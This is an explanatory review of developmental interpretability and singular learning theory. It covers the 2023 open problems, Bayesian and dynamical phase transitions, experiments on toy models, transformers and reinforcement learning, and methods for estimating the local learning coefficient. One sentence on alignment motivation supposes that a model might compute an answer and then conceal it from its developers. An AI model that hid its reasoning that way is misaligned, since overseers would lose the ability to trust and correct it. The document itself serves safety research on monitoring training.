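# The 2023 Open Problems in Developmental Interpretability

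## What were the 2023 open problems, and what theory do they assume?

Developmental interpretability is a field of AI safety research that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error, on small batches of data. Most interpretability research searches the finished network for circuits, which are parts that carry out identifiable computations. Developmental interpretability instead studies checkpoints saved during training, in the hope that structure is easier to understand while it forms than once it is complete.

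Developmental interpretability takes its mathematics from singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over some twenty years. SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. It predicts that as a model learns from more data, it can jump from one kind of solution to a qualitatively different one. The 2023 open problems concern whether these jumps correspond to the sudden changes that researchers see when they train real networks, and what the correspondence would reveal about the structures inside those networks.

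### The summit and its documents

The problems came out of the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, which ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023. Lin (2023), *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, lists a week of tutorials, live-streamed from the Topos Institute, and a week of research talks. The organisers hoped to teach singular learning theory to alignment researchers and start collaborations, according to their announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*.

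On 12 July 2023, four people from this circle published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, an outline of the new field. They were Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, both trained in theoretical physics; Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student with a background in mathematics; and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had established the research agenda. The outline posed six questions and promised a separate post on open problems. In February 2024 Timaeus, the research organisation that had grown out of the group, mentioned "a list of open problems in DevInterp & SLT" among its resources in *Timaeus's First Four Months*. That update gives only the list's name, so its date and contents are unconfirmed, and the problems below come only from the July post.

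MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, a page from a training programme for alignment researchers, set applicants an entrance task of spending ten hours on a small open problem of their choice. For inspiration, it directed them to a "list of project ideas", which may or may not be the same as the 2023 open problems.

### The theory

A network's loss landscape is the surface formed by treating each possible setting of its parameters as a point in a space, with the loss as the height above that point. SGD follows a single, mostly downhill path across this surface, while Bayesian learning uses the whole surface. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings, called the prior, and reweights it as data come in to give the posterior. After n data points, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ(w)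 is the average loss of w on those points (here, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data). Settings that fit badly therefore lose weight exponentially fast as n grows.

Classical statistics has a simple account of how the posterior develops from there. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explains that this account requires different parameters to give different models, and even an infinitesimal change in the parameters to change the model. When both conditions hold, the posterior settles into a Gaussian bell curve around the best parameter and narrows as data accumulate. Neural networks violate both conditions. For example, a ReLU unit, a common component, passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out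 of it leaves the network behaving exactly as before.

Degeneracy is the presence of directions in which parameters can move with little or no change in loss. Murfet called the ReLU kind "boring" because one can identify it from the architecture without knowing what the network has learned. The degeneracy that matters in SLT varies across the loss landscape, since different ways of solving a task leave different amounts of freedom in the parameters.

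The learning coefficient puts a number on this freedom. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which older texts call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The loss here is the population loss, averaged over the whole data distribution rather than one finite dataset. A lower λ means more volume remains at a strict tolerance, so the landscape is more degenerate and the model is simpler in SLT's sense.

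Two models with one parameter each show how the exponent arises. If the loss is w², it is at most ε when |w| ≤ ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the condition becomes |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide, because w⁴ is much flatter near its minimum. Counting parameters or minima would not distinguish the two models, since each has one parameter and a single minimum at w = 0.

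The same reasoning extends to more parameters and gives the rule Murfet used in the interview. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of d squares, the low-loss settings fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. For a model with ten parameters, λ = 5 if the sum has ten squares. If it has only eight, two parameters are free, the minima form a plane, and λ = 4.

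Sums of squares lack the singularities that give the theory its name. A simple example with a singularity is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, on a task where the right output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The perfect solutions therefore form two lines that cross at the origin, and the crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of solutions stops being a smooth curve or surface. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area where (w₁w₂)² ≤ ε is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2. The full definition of λ allows for the logarithmic factor. A regular loss in two parameters, w₁² + w₂², has a low-loss area of πε and λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the two areas are about 0.22 and 0.0003.

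The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent measured in a small neighbourhood of one parameter setting, such as a training checkpoint. It can differ between solutions that are equally accurate. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, every point on either axis has zero loss, but away from the origin the LLC is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for large networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters around the checkpoint.

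Volume matters in Bayesian learning because n data points barely distinguish between parameter settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n. A region's posterior weight therefore depends on both its lowest loss and the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of that minimum. When n is small, a highly degenerate region with a mediocre loss can hold most of the weight. As n grows, low loss matters more, and the weight can shift quite suddenly to a region with a lower loss and a higher LLC. This shift is a Bayesian phase transition, and Watanabe's free energy formula describes the tradeoff between loss and LLC for large n.

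In 2023 it was unclear how much of this carried over to practice. Liam Carroll, whom Murfet supervised, wrote that June in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning were still speculative. Murfet told Filan that his own group had been sceptical at about that time, even about toy systems. The formula holds as n becomes large, and unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent the predicted jumps from appearing at any realistic amount of data.

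### The six questions

With these terms in place, the questions in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* are as follows, in slightly plainer words than the original:

- Does enough of a network's structure form in phase transitions for them to be a useful framework for interpretability?
- Which quantities should researchers measure in order to detect phase transitions during training?
- What is the right mathematical theory of the structure that emerges, whether that structure turns out to be circuits or something else?
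- How does universality, the tendency of different networks to develop similar internal structures, relate to the universality classes of physics?
- Is there a precise, general relationship between the transitions in SGD training and those of the Bayesian posterior?
- How does the formation of structures such as circuits relate to changes in the geometry of singularities?

The founders had two main examples in mind when they asked whether structure forms in transitions. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it then will follow again. Nelson Elhage and colleagues had studied a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In both cases, researchers had seen structure appear abruptly. The founders' working hypothesis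 was that enough of a network's knowledge, though not all of it, arises this way, and they made testing this an immediate priority.

The question about measurement borrows the term "susceptibility" from physics, where it means how strongly a measured property responds to a small change. Certain physical quantities diverge at a second-order phase transition, which makes the transition easy to spot. SLT had two candidate measures in 2023, the learning coefficient and the related singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the fit to the data varies across the posterior. The founders conceded that they did not know how to devise finer measures and did not understand the mathematical nature of the order that emerges.

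Universality matters because a science of interpretability needs results that carry over from one network to the next. The founders compared networks to mice, which are each unique but have organs that fit together in the same way. Physics has a strong version of this idea, in which very different materials follow the same laws near a second-order transition and so belong to one universality class. But in a comment on Timaeus's *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), Murfet classed the posterior's jump as data grows as a first-order transition. First-order transitions, such as melting ice, do not generally have universality classes. The physics the founders hoped to borrow may therefore not cover the transitions that SLT predicts most directly.

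Much of the programme depends on the relationship between SGD and the posterior. SLT describes how a distribution over all parameters changes as the amount of data grows, whereas a training run is a single point moving through the loss landscape over time. The founders acknowledged that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, but conjectured that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions are phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both processes. This shared cause makes a correspondence plausible, but it does not determine when a given training run will undergo a transition, or whether it will pass through the same regions in the same order as the posterior.

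The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pressed this point in a later review of the post. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SLT describes an ideal learner that nobody can run, and Kosoy wanted the theory extended to SGD or another tractable algorithm. Kosoy also objected that SLT covers singular models in general and does not explain why particular architectures, such as the transformer used in today's language models, work so well. Finally, Kosoy doubted that phase transitions should be the central focus of the research, because SLT might explain how networks generalise to new data whether or not transitions are common.

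The question about circuits and singularities is the most ambitious of the six. The founders drew on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that lets one read a program as a record of the steps that built it from basic parts. They hoped to read the history of transitions over training in a similar way, as a record of how the network's "program" formed. In 2023 this was a guiding intuition, supported by some preliminary work on a different class of models.

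### How the programme could fail, and what it was for

The founders also listed four ways the agenda might fail. Transitions could be too infrequent, if only a few large structures such as induction heads appear abruptly and almost everything else accumulates gradually. They could be too frequent, happening almost constantly in some part of the weights, so that tracking them would not simplify the analysis. They could be too large, each involving most of the model, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or the structures could be too isolated from one another to combine into a quantitative understanding of the final model.

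The founders answered the worry about size by citing evidence that learning is local. Li and colleagues had found in 2021 that networks perform very well even when training can move them only within an extremely low-dimensional subspace, and work on pruning had shown that many weights can be deleted with little loss of performance. The subspace result supports locality less than it seems to, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every weight, so a low-dimensional change can still be spread over the entire model. Pruning bears more directly on whether a small set of weights is responsible for a network's performance, though it concerns finished networks more than the transitions during training.

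The near-term plan had two phases. In the first, which would last six months, the group would run sanity checks on networks whose final circuits were already known, beginning with the toy model of superposition and then induction heads. They would use the loss, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation to look for transitions during training, and save checkpoints at each one. They would then try to identify which weights change at each transition, which control the change and which play no part. They would also examine the checkpoints with existing interpretability methods and compare the findings with the circuits at the end of training. In the second phase, they would build new theoretical and experimental tools. By February 2024 Timaeus considered the approach viable, although it had found discrete stages only in language models of up to three million parameters.

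For alignment, developmental interpretability was meant, at a minimum, to detect when structural changes happen during training, localise them to a subset of the weights, and relate them to what the network already computes. Safety evaluators would then know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could intervene before a dangerous capability or a misaligned value formed, or abort the run. The founders' underlying argument was that testing inputs and outputs cannot in general establish that a system works as its developers think it does. For example, a model might compute an answer and then conceal it.

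A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* objected that detecting transitions would not help with alignment unless researchers could also understand them, since detectors would be "firing all the time". Murfet replied that transitions probably range in scale from the onset of in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt) down to the storage of a single feature. Murfet did not expect the small transitions to swamp researchers, because they are hard to see, but acknowledged that the transitions that matter for alignment might all be small and out of reach without a great deal of compute or very sophisticated ideas. Murfet considered the major open problem to be how far down the scale researchers can get with reasonable compute.

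### From Timaeus to Resolution

Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus in late October 2023 to pursue this agenda with Murfet, on a grant of $142,000. In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and other Timaeus researchers founded a larger nonprofit, Sequent, with staff from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Two weeks after the launch it changed its name to Resolution, because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. Irving, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, connected the new name with the resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting a singular shape in a smooth form, which Watanabe also used to compute learning coefficients. In its launch announcement (2026), the nonprofit set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and listed SLT as one of several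 research bets, alongside scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and game theory. In July the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, which the funder's chief executive called its largest grant yet for technical AI safety, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of that, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money supports Resolution's whole portfolio, and neither announcement gives the share that will go to developmental interpretability.

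## Do the sudden changes seen in training match the theory's phase transitions?

The founders conjectured that most of the sudden changes in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. For Bayesian learning, Watanabe's free energy formula gives the precise prediction needed to test this. Experiments are needed to determine whether SGD follows anything similar and how much of a network's structure forms through phase transitions.

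### The free energy formula

The free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the region's posterior weight, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most weight. For a region around a local minimum of the loss, Watanabe's formula gives, when n is large,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient at that minimum. The formula follows from the earlier volume argument. The settings that matter each have a weight of roughly exp(−nL), and together they fill a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ ln n.

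The first term penalizes poor fit to the data, and the second penalizes complexity. The first grows much faster, since between a thousand and a million data points, n increases a thousandfold while ln n doubles. The full formula also has smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior.

Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and a learning coefficient 10 higher. B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about n = 9,118. Because free energy is a logarithm, a modest difference in it means a huge difference in posterior weight. At n = 5,000, A outweighs B by a factor of about e³⁵. If the two regions hold all the weight between them, A's share falls from 99% at n = 8,600 to 1% by n = 9,640. A 12% increase in the data therefore moves almost the whole posterior, although both free energies change smoothly throughout. The smaller terms in the free energy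 can shift when the jump happens. For example, a constant of 5 units in A's favour would delay it to about n = 9,680.

The formula includes the amount of data but not the number of training steps. The posterior for 5,000 examples is in region A, and further computation on those examples will not move it. SGD, however, can pass over the same examples hundreds of times and keep changing the network, at a speed that depends on the learning rate and batch size. Murfet told Filan that going from the posterior's behavior to SGD's was not a rigorously justified step, but that one might assume the two processes are similar, make a prediction, and check it.

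### Is an S-shaped loss curve a phase transition?

A loss curve that plateaus, drops steeply and plateaus again looks like a backwards S. When Timaeus announced its launch, a commenter asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. The commenter knew of many S-shaped curves, but of no clear case where the minimum of some energy-like quantity had changed, as the physics definition requires. They suspected that induction heads produce the shape through multi-component learning instead.

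In a small example of multi-component learning, a capability needs two components with strengths a and b, and the loss is (1 − ab)². The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both grow slowly while they are close to zero. As they get larger, they speed up each other's growth, and the loss drops steeply before levelling off.

Murfet replied by distinguishing two meanings of "phase transition". In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior jumps as n grows. A dynamical transition happens within a single training run, when one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) strongly influences the run for a time and then another critical point takes over. Multi-component learning can satisfy the second definition. In the example, a = b = 0 and every setting with ab = 1 are critical points. The commenter suggested that toy cases like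 this are clearly dynamical transitions, and Murfet agreed.

SLT gives a reason to expect a connection, because critical points of the loss also determine where the posterior concentrates. When a run moves from critical point α to critical point β, the posterior may make the same move at some value of n. The run has lowered the loss, so β fits better. If β also has the higher LLC, the two free energies cross as in the example above, and a Bayesian transition exists. If β has the lower LLC, it has the lower free energy at every n for which the formula holds, so the two don't cross. For large n, then, the main thing to check is whether the LLC rises. Murfet acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

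The check is convenient, but passing it is fairly weak evidence for SLT in particular. Other theories, such as the theory of deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear units), also predict that training moves from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss.

### The toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest comparison. Its network compresses six features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them, with only one feature active at a time. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane. The team proved that certain arrangements are critical points of the loss, including some where the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the five-sided arrangement, the network represents five features and ignores the sixth, with a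 loss of 0.069 and a learning coefficient of 7. In the six-sided arrangement, it represents all six, the loss falls to 0.048 and the coefficient rises to 8.5. The coefficient rises because representing the sixth feature constrains three parameters that were previously free, and each adds 0.5.

For the Bayesian posterior, the free energy formula predicted a jump from five sides to six at about n = 600. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, using ten datasets for each, and found the jump between 600 and 700. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, but it worked here with a few hundred examples. Below about 400 examples, Chen and colleagues could not classify the samples reliably.

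They then trained the same network with SGD. One set of runs started close to a four-sided arrangement, to make transitions easy to see, and trained for 4,500 epochs on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. Another set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss plateaued at the values of the known critical points, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. Because the dataset stayed the same size throughout each run, the posterior did not change while the network went through several transitions.

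The Bayesian posterior and SGD shared a set of critical points but did not move between them in the same way. The clearest jump in the posterior, from five sides to six, never appeared in the SGD runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible in SGD but very improbable at any given step, because a Bayesian jump can connect regions that are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier. In July 2023 the founders had written that they had verified the details of the relationship between the two kinds of transition by hand in this model. Chen and colleagues were more careful in the paper that followed in October, where they wrote that the two kinds are not necessarily related.

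It proposed a one-way claim instead, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: wherever SGD makes a dynamical transition, the posterior also shifts between the same two regions at some sample size n. The paper's analysis supported this for most of the observed transitions but was inconclusive for two early ones, where the constant terms matter. Many of the observed transitions also involve four-sided arrangements, where the loss function lacks analyticity, a smoothness condition that SLT's main theorems assume.

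### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of a transformer, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, inferred the stages from measurements made during training. They estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints throughout training and treated plateaus in its curve as boundaries between stages. They looked for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage only after setting these boundaries.

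They did this for a language model with about 3 million parameters and for a model with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression in context. The second model sees pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and has to predict the next output. Each run divided into five stages. They found no significant change in the fifth stage of either model. The other four stages were as follows.

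| Model | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts to use position; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop; LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
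| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Copes less well with unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero; LLC falls |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse of weights spreads to earlier layers; LLC falls |

The result is stronger because the team used the LLC to find the boundaries without any information about n-grams or induction heads. Similar boundaries appeared when they repeated training from other random starting points. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not reveal the boundaries.

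The order of the stages is weaker evidence for SLT, because multi-component learning would predict much the same order. A model cannot learn three-token sequences before it can use position, and an induction head depends on a previous-token head. Hoogland and colleagues left it to future work to establish that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, although the title of their paper implies it.

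Three of the eight stages in the table also depart from the standard picture, in which the LLC rises as the loss falls. The formula permits simplification, since a region with equal loss and a lower LLC has lower free energy. But it does not explain why simplification should come late in training, and the team called fully explaining these stages an open problem.

Another difficulty is that the formula, like the LLC itself, applies to local minima. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, which accompanied the paper, concedes that the training of realistic models is not well described as a path between isolated critical points, because the gradients never come close to zero. It calls using the LLC along the training path a "slight sleight of hand", and its working hypothesis is that the model sits at a critical point for some subset of the data. The changes in transformers therefore do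 not clearly meet even Murfet's definition of a dynamical transition.

### From phase transitions to developmental stages

After these experiments, Timaeus switched to the term "developmental stages", borrowed from biology. It explained in February 2024 that the transitions in the two transformers were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps. In the table, the fourth stage of the regression model lasts 194,000 steps, and the stage in which induction heads form takes up half of the first 17,000 steps of the language model's training.

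The change of words also changed the claim. The founders had asked whether enough structure forms in phase transitions, and had warned that the approach could fail if transitions might be too infrequent. Timaeus now expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable. But stages that run from one plateau to the next cover all of training, so any structure must form during some stage. The claim is informative only if particular structures start and finish forming close to the stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues showed that this roughly holds for a handful of large changes, and they expected only such large changes to show up in the LLC curve. Nobody has measured what share of a network's structure forms this way. In May 2024 Murfet still considered it unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large models.

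### Structure that forms and then fades

Another approach is to vary the data and see whether the theory can account for how training changes. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues did this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), using a transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The task was again to infer a linear rule from examples, but the rules came from a fixed set whose size, M, varied from 1 to 32,768. They also included a case with unlimited rules.

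Training can lead to two solutions. The general one is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule. The specialised one has in some way memorised the M training rules and identifies which one fits the context. The specialised solution has the lower loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but as M grows, this advantage shrinks and the solution's complexity should increase because it has more rules to store. According to the free energy formula, both changes raise the amount of data needed before the specialised solution has the lower free energy. If this account is right, training should go straight to the specialised solution when M is small, pass through the general one first when M is intermediate, and stay with the general one when M is large.

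The transformers behaved this way. With M between 16 and 128, the loss on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the transformer specialised. With M of 362 or more, the transformer approximated ridge regression and stayed there. The theory was explaining patterns that were already known. Raventós and colleagues had found the threshold in 2023, and Panwar and colleagues had found the detour through ridge regression in 2024. The new evidence was that the estimated LLC of the specialised solution increased with M and overtook that of the general solution at about the point where the detour began.

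The observed changes match the theory only in part. The LLC of the specialised solution stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because the transformers had only partly implemented it. Carroll and colleagues also measured complexity in fully trained networks, whose solutions may differ from those that shaped earlier training. And under the Bayesian account, the specialised solution must eventually replace ridge regression for every finite M, yet above the threshold the transformers kept approximating ridge regression. They may have lacked capacity or training time, or SGD may follow a different rule. The team refers to "dynamic internal model selection", a still unknown principle that depends mainly on loss and LLC.

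### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards, and its own behaviour affects what data it sees. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to this setting. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward, replaces the loss, and n counts episodes of experience. The posterior switches from a simple policy to a better, more complex one at the value n* that satisfies

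n* / ln n* = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret)

With the numbers from the earlier example, the right-hand side is 10/0.01 = 1,000, which again gives n* ≈ 9,118. The proof covers optimal policies in environments where no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point, such as deterministic environments that the network can solve. For the suboptimal policies where a run pauses during training, the formula needs an additional condition that researchers must verify case by case.

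The experiment used a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid that earns a larger reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the grid in the other 60%. Training typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top-left corner, reaching the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 runs, the mean LLC estimates for the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, and regret dropped sharply at each transition.

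Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. Under some other settings, the mouse skipped the corner-seeking phase. The LLC also drifted down in the last phase while the policy barely changed, so the network became simpler at nearly constant performance.

### Does extrapolation fail at transitions?

In a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the user johnswentworth argued that the founders had undersold their case. In the commenter's view, a model changes slowly within a phase, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading. At a phase transition, the change is sudden and extrapolation fails, so these are the crucial points to detect for safety.

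The argument depends on transitions being fast, and the transformer stages often are not. A change that takes 194,000 steps leaves plenty of time to react. Extrapolation can still fail if the observer is watching the wrong quantity. In the later stages of the regression model, performance on typical inputs kept improving while performance on unusually large inputs got worse. In Carroll and colleagues' runs with intermediate M, someone who looked at the loss on new rules early on would have predicted a general solver, but training produced a specialist. The corner-seeking mouse collects a fair amount of cheese, so its rising reward doesn't show that it is heading for the corner.

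So transitions are still worth watching because the mechanism changes during them, whether quickly or slowly. A slow change may even give some warning. In the language model, the attention heads that later made up the induction circuit began to interact during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. However, Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to look at because they had seen the finished circuit, and picking them out in advance would be harder.

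### Kosoy's missing link

None of these experiments establishes the link between Bayesian inference and SGD that Vanessa Kosoy said was missing. Kosoy suggested looking for it through Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms, which take random steps through parameter space and, given enough time, visit each region in proportion to its posterior weight. Some geometric quantity might control how long this takes, much as the learning coefficient controls how much data a learner needs.

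*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) makes progress in this direction by studying Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. The paper finds that, along a connected set of minima with equal loss, the noise pulls the process from less singular parts towards more singular ones, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. This could help explain why the LLC drifts down while performance stays the same. The result covers exact minima and leaves near-minima as an open question, so it does not yet explain how a run gets from a plateau to a region with lower loss. SGD's noise also differs from the noise in Langevin dynamics because it comes from the choice of batches. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) instead relates SGD to Bayesian inference by treating training as a type of fractal diffusion, with LLC estimates as a main ingredient.

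The general relationship between the theory's phase transitions and the sudden changes seen in training is still unknown. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Elliott and colleagues call it an open challenge and use the Bayesian theory as a source of predictions to test on SGD. This approach is reasonable, and the predictions have held up well in small networks. Until this relationship is understood, though, nobody can predict which Bayesian transitions a training run will reproduce, or at which step.

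Kosoy also wanted the programme to focus on generalisation instead of transitions, because alignment methods must themselves generalise correctly from limited data. Murfet has divided the generalisation puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks SLT comes close to resolving. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise so well on natural data, which Murfet regards as far from resolved. Even the first question leaves several problems open, including the gap between the Bayesian posterior and SGD. The programme would therefore still need to connect the two if it focused on generalisation instead of transitions.

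## What should be measured to detect and locate new structure?

In 2023 the founders had two candidate measures, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation. The singular fluctuation is based on the variance of each data point's log-probability across the posterior. It is half the sum of these variances over the dataset, in expectation for a very large dataset. Each measure gives one number for a whole network, so a jump could show that something had changed, but not where or what the network had learned. Researchers have since worked on estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) reliably in large networks and on breaking it down into finer measurements.

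### How to estimate an LLC

Nobody can directly measure the volume of a region in millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore rearranged the free energy formula to give λ ≈ (F − nL)/ln n. The free energy is as hard to calculate as the volume, but Watanabe had proved in 2013 that an average loss can stand in for F/n. The average runs over a flattened version of the posterior, in which a setting w has a weight proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), with β = 1/ln n. The factor β, called the inverse temperature, lets samples spread further from the minimum than they would under the ordinary posterior. Substituting the average gives the estimator:

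λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the checkpoint)

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy relative of SGD:

1. Start from a copy of the checkpoint.
2. Take a small downhill step on a random batch of data, with a weak pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise in every parameter.
3. Repeat this many times, recording the loss at each step.
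4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's own loss, and multiply by nβ.

In a highly degenerate region, the noise can move the parameters a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

The loss w⁴, which has a learning coefficient of 1/4, is a good check on the estimate. With t = nβ, the total weight of all settings of w is the integral of exp(−tw⁴), which is proportional to t^(−1/4). The average of w⁴ is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this total with respect to t, which is 1/(4t). Multiplying by t gives an estimate of 1/4, which matches the learning coefficient. With n = 1,000, t is about 145 and the average excess loss is about 0.0017. For the loss w², the average is twice as large and the estimate is 1/2.

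In this example t cancels, so any value of β gives the right answer. In a real network the choice of β matters, because the loss does not follow a single power of the distance from the minimum and because the pull towards the checkpoint also affects the average.

### Tests against known answers

Watanabe's theorem assumes that the samples follow the flattened posterior. To find out whether SGLD samples from it closely enough, researchers need networks whose true LLC they know. The main example is deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients Miki Aoyagi has derived exactly. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in a row, so they can compute only what a single matrix could, but their loss landscapes have complicated singularities.

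Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that their LLC estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's values. The comparison was slightly indirect because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, whereas they measured the LLC at one solution chosen at random. They also tested small ReLU networks, where SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a slower method that uses the full dataset at every step. Both methods could still be wrong, and Furman and Lau considered accuracy in nonlinear networks an open question until mathematicians derive true LLC values for them. Exact methods are still far from providing those values. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) handles any polynomial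 loss, but only with two parameters.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, made the test stricter by generating solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They compared five samplers. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts the step size separately for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range and better at ranking solutions by their LLC. Its failures were also easier to notice, because its estimates exploded when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

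Even the better sampler had a bias that depended on the landscape. It overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions, while plain SGLD underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. If the bias shifts as the network moves to a more degenerate region, part of the measured change is an artefact. This is a particular concern for developmental work because researchers often defend uncalibrated estimates by saying that only relative changes matter.

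No theorem explains why the samplers work as well as they do. Existing convergence proofs typically require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails with two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the samplers' local success an open theoretical problem.

Measuring checkpoints during training raises two further difficulties. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues found that a badly chosen step size could make the sampler move to a different phase with a lower loss. And if the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the samples may have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative.

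### Language models with billions of parameters

Since nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, researchers have looked for another quantity that should vary with it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compressibility in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. In a more degenerate region, one can round the weights more coarsely before the loss rises, so a network with a lower LLC should be easier to compress. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and public training checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of distinct weight values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98.

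The fit is less impressive than it looks because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similarly shaped curves. A stronger test would compare networks with the same training time and loss but different LLCs.
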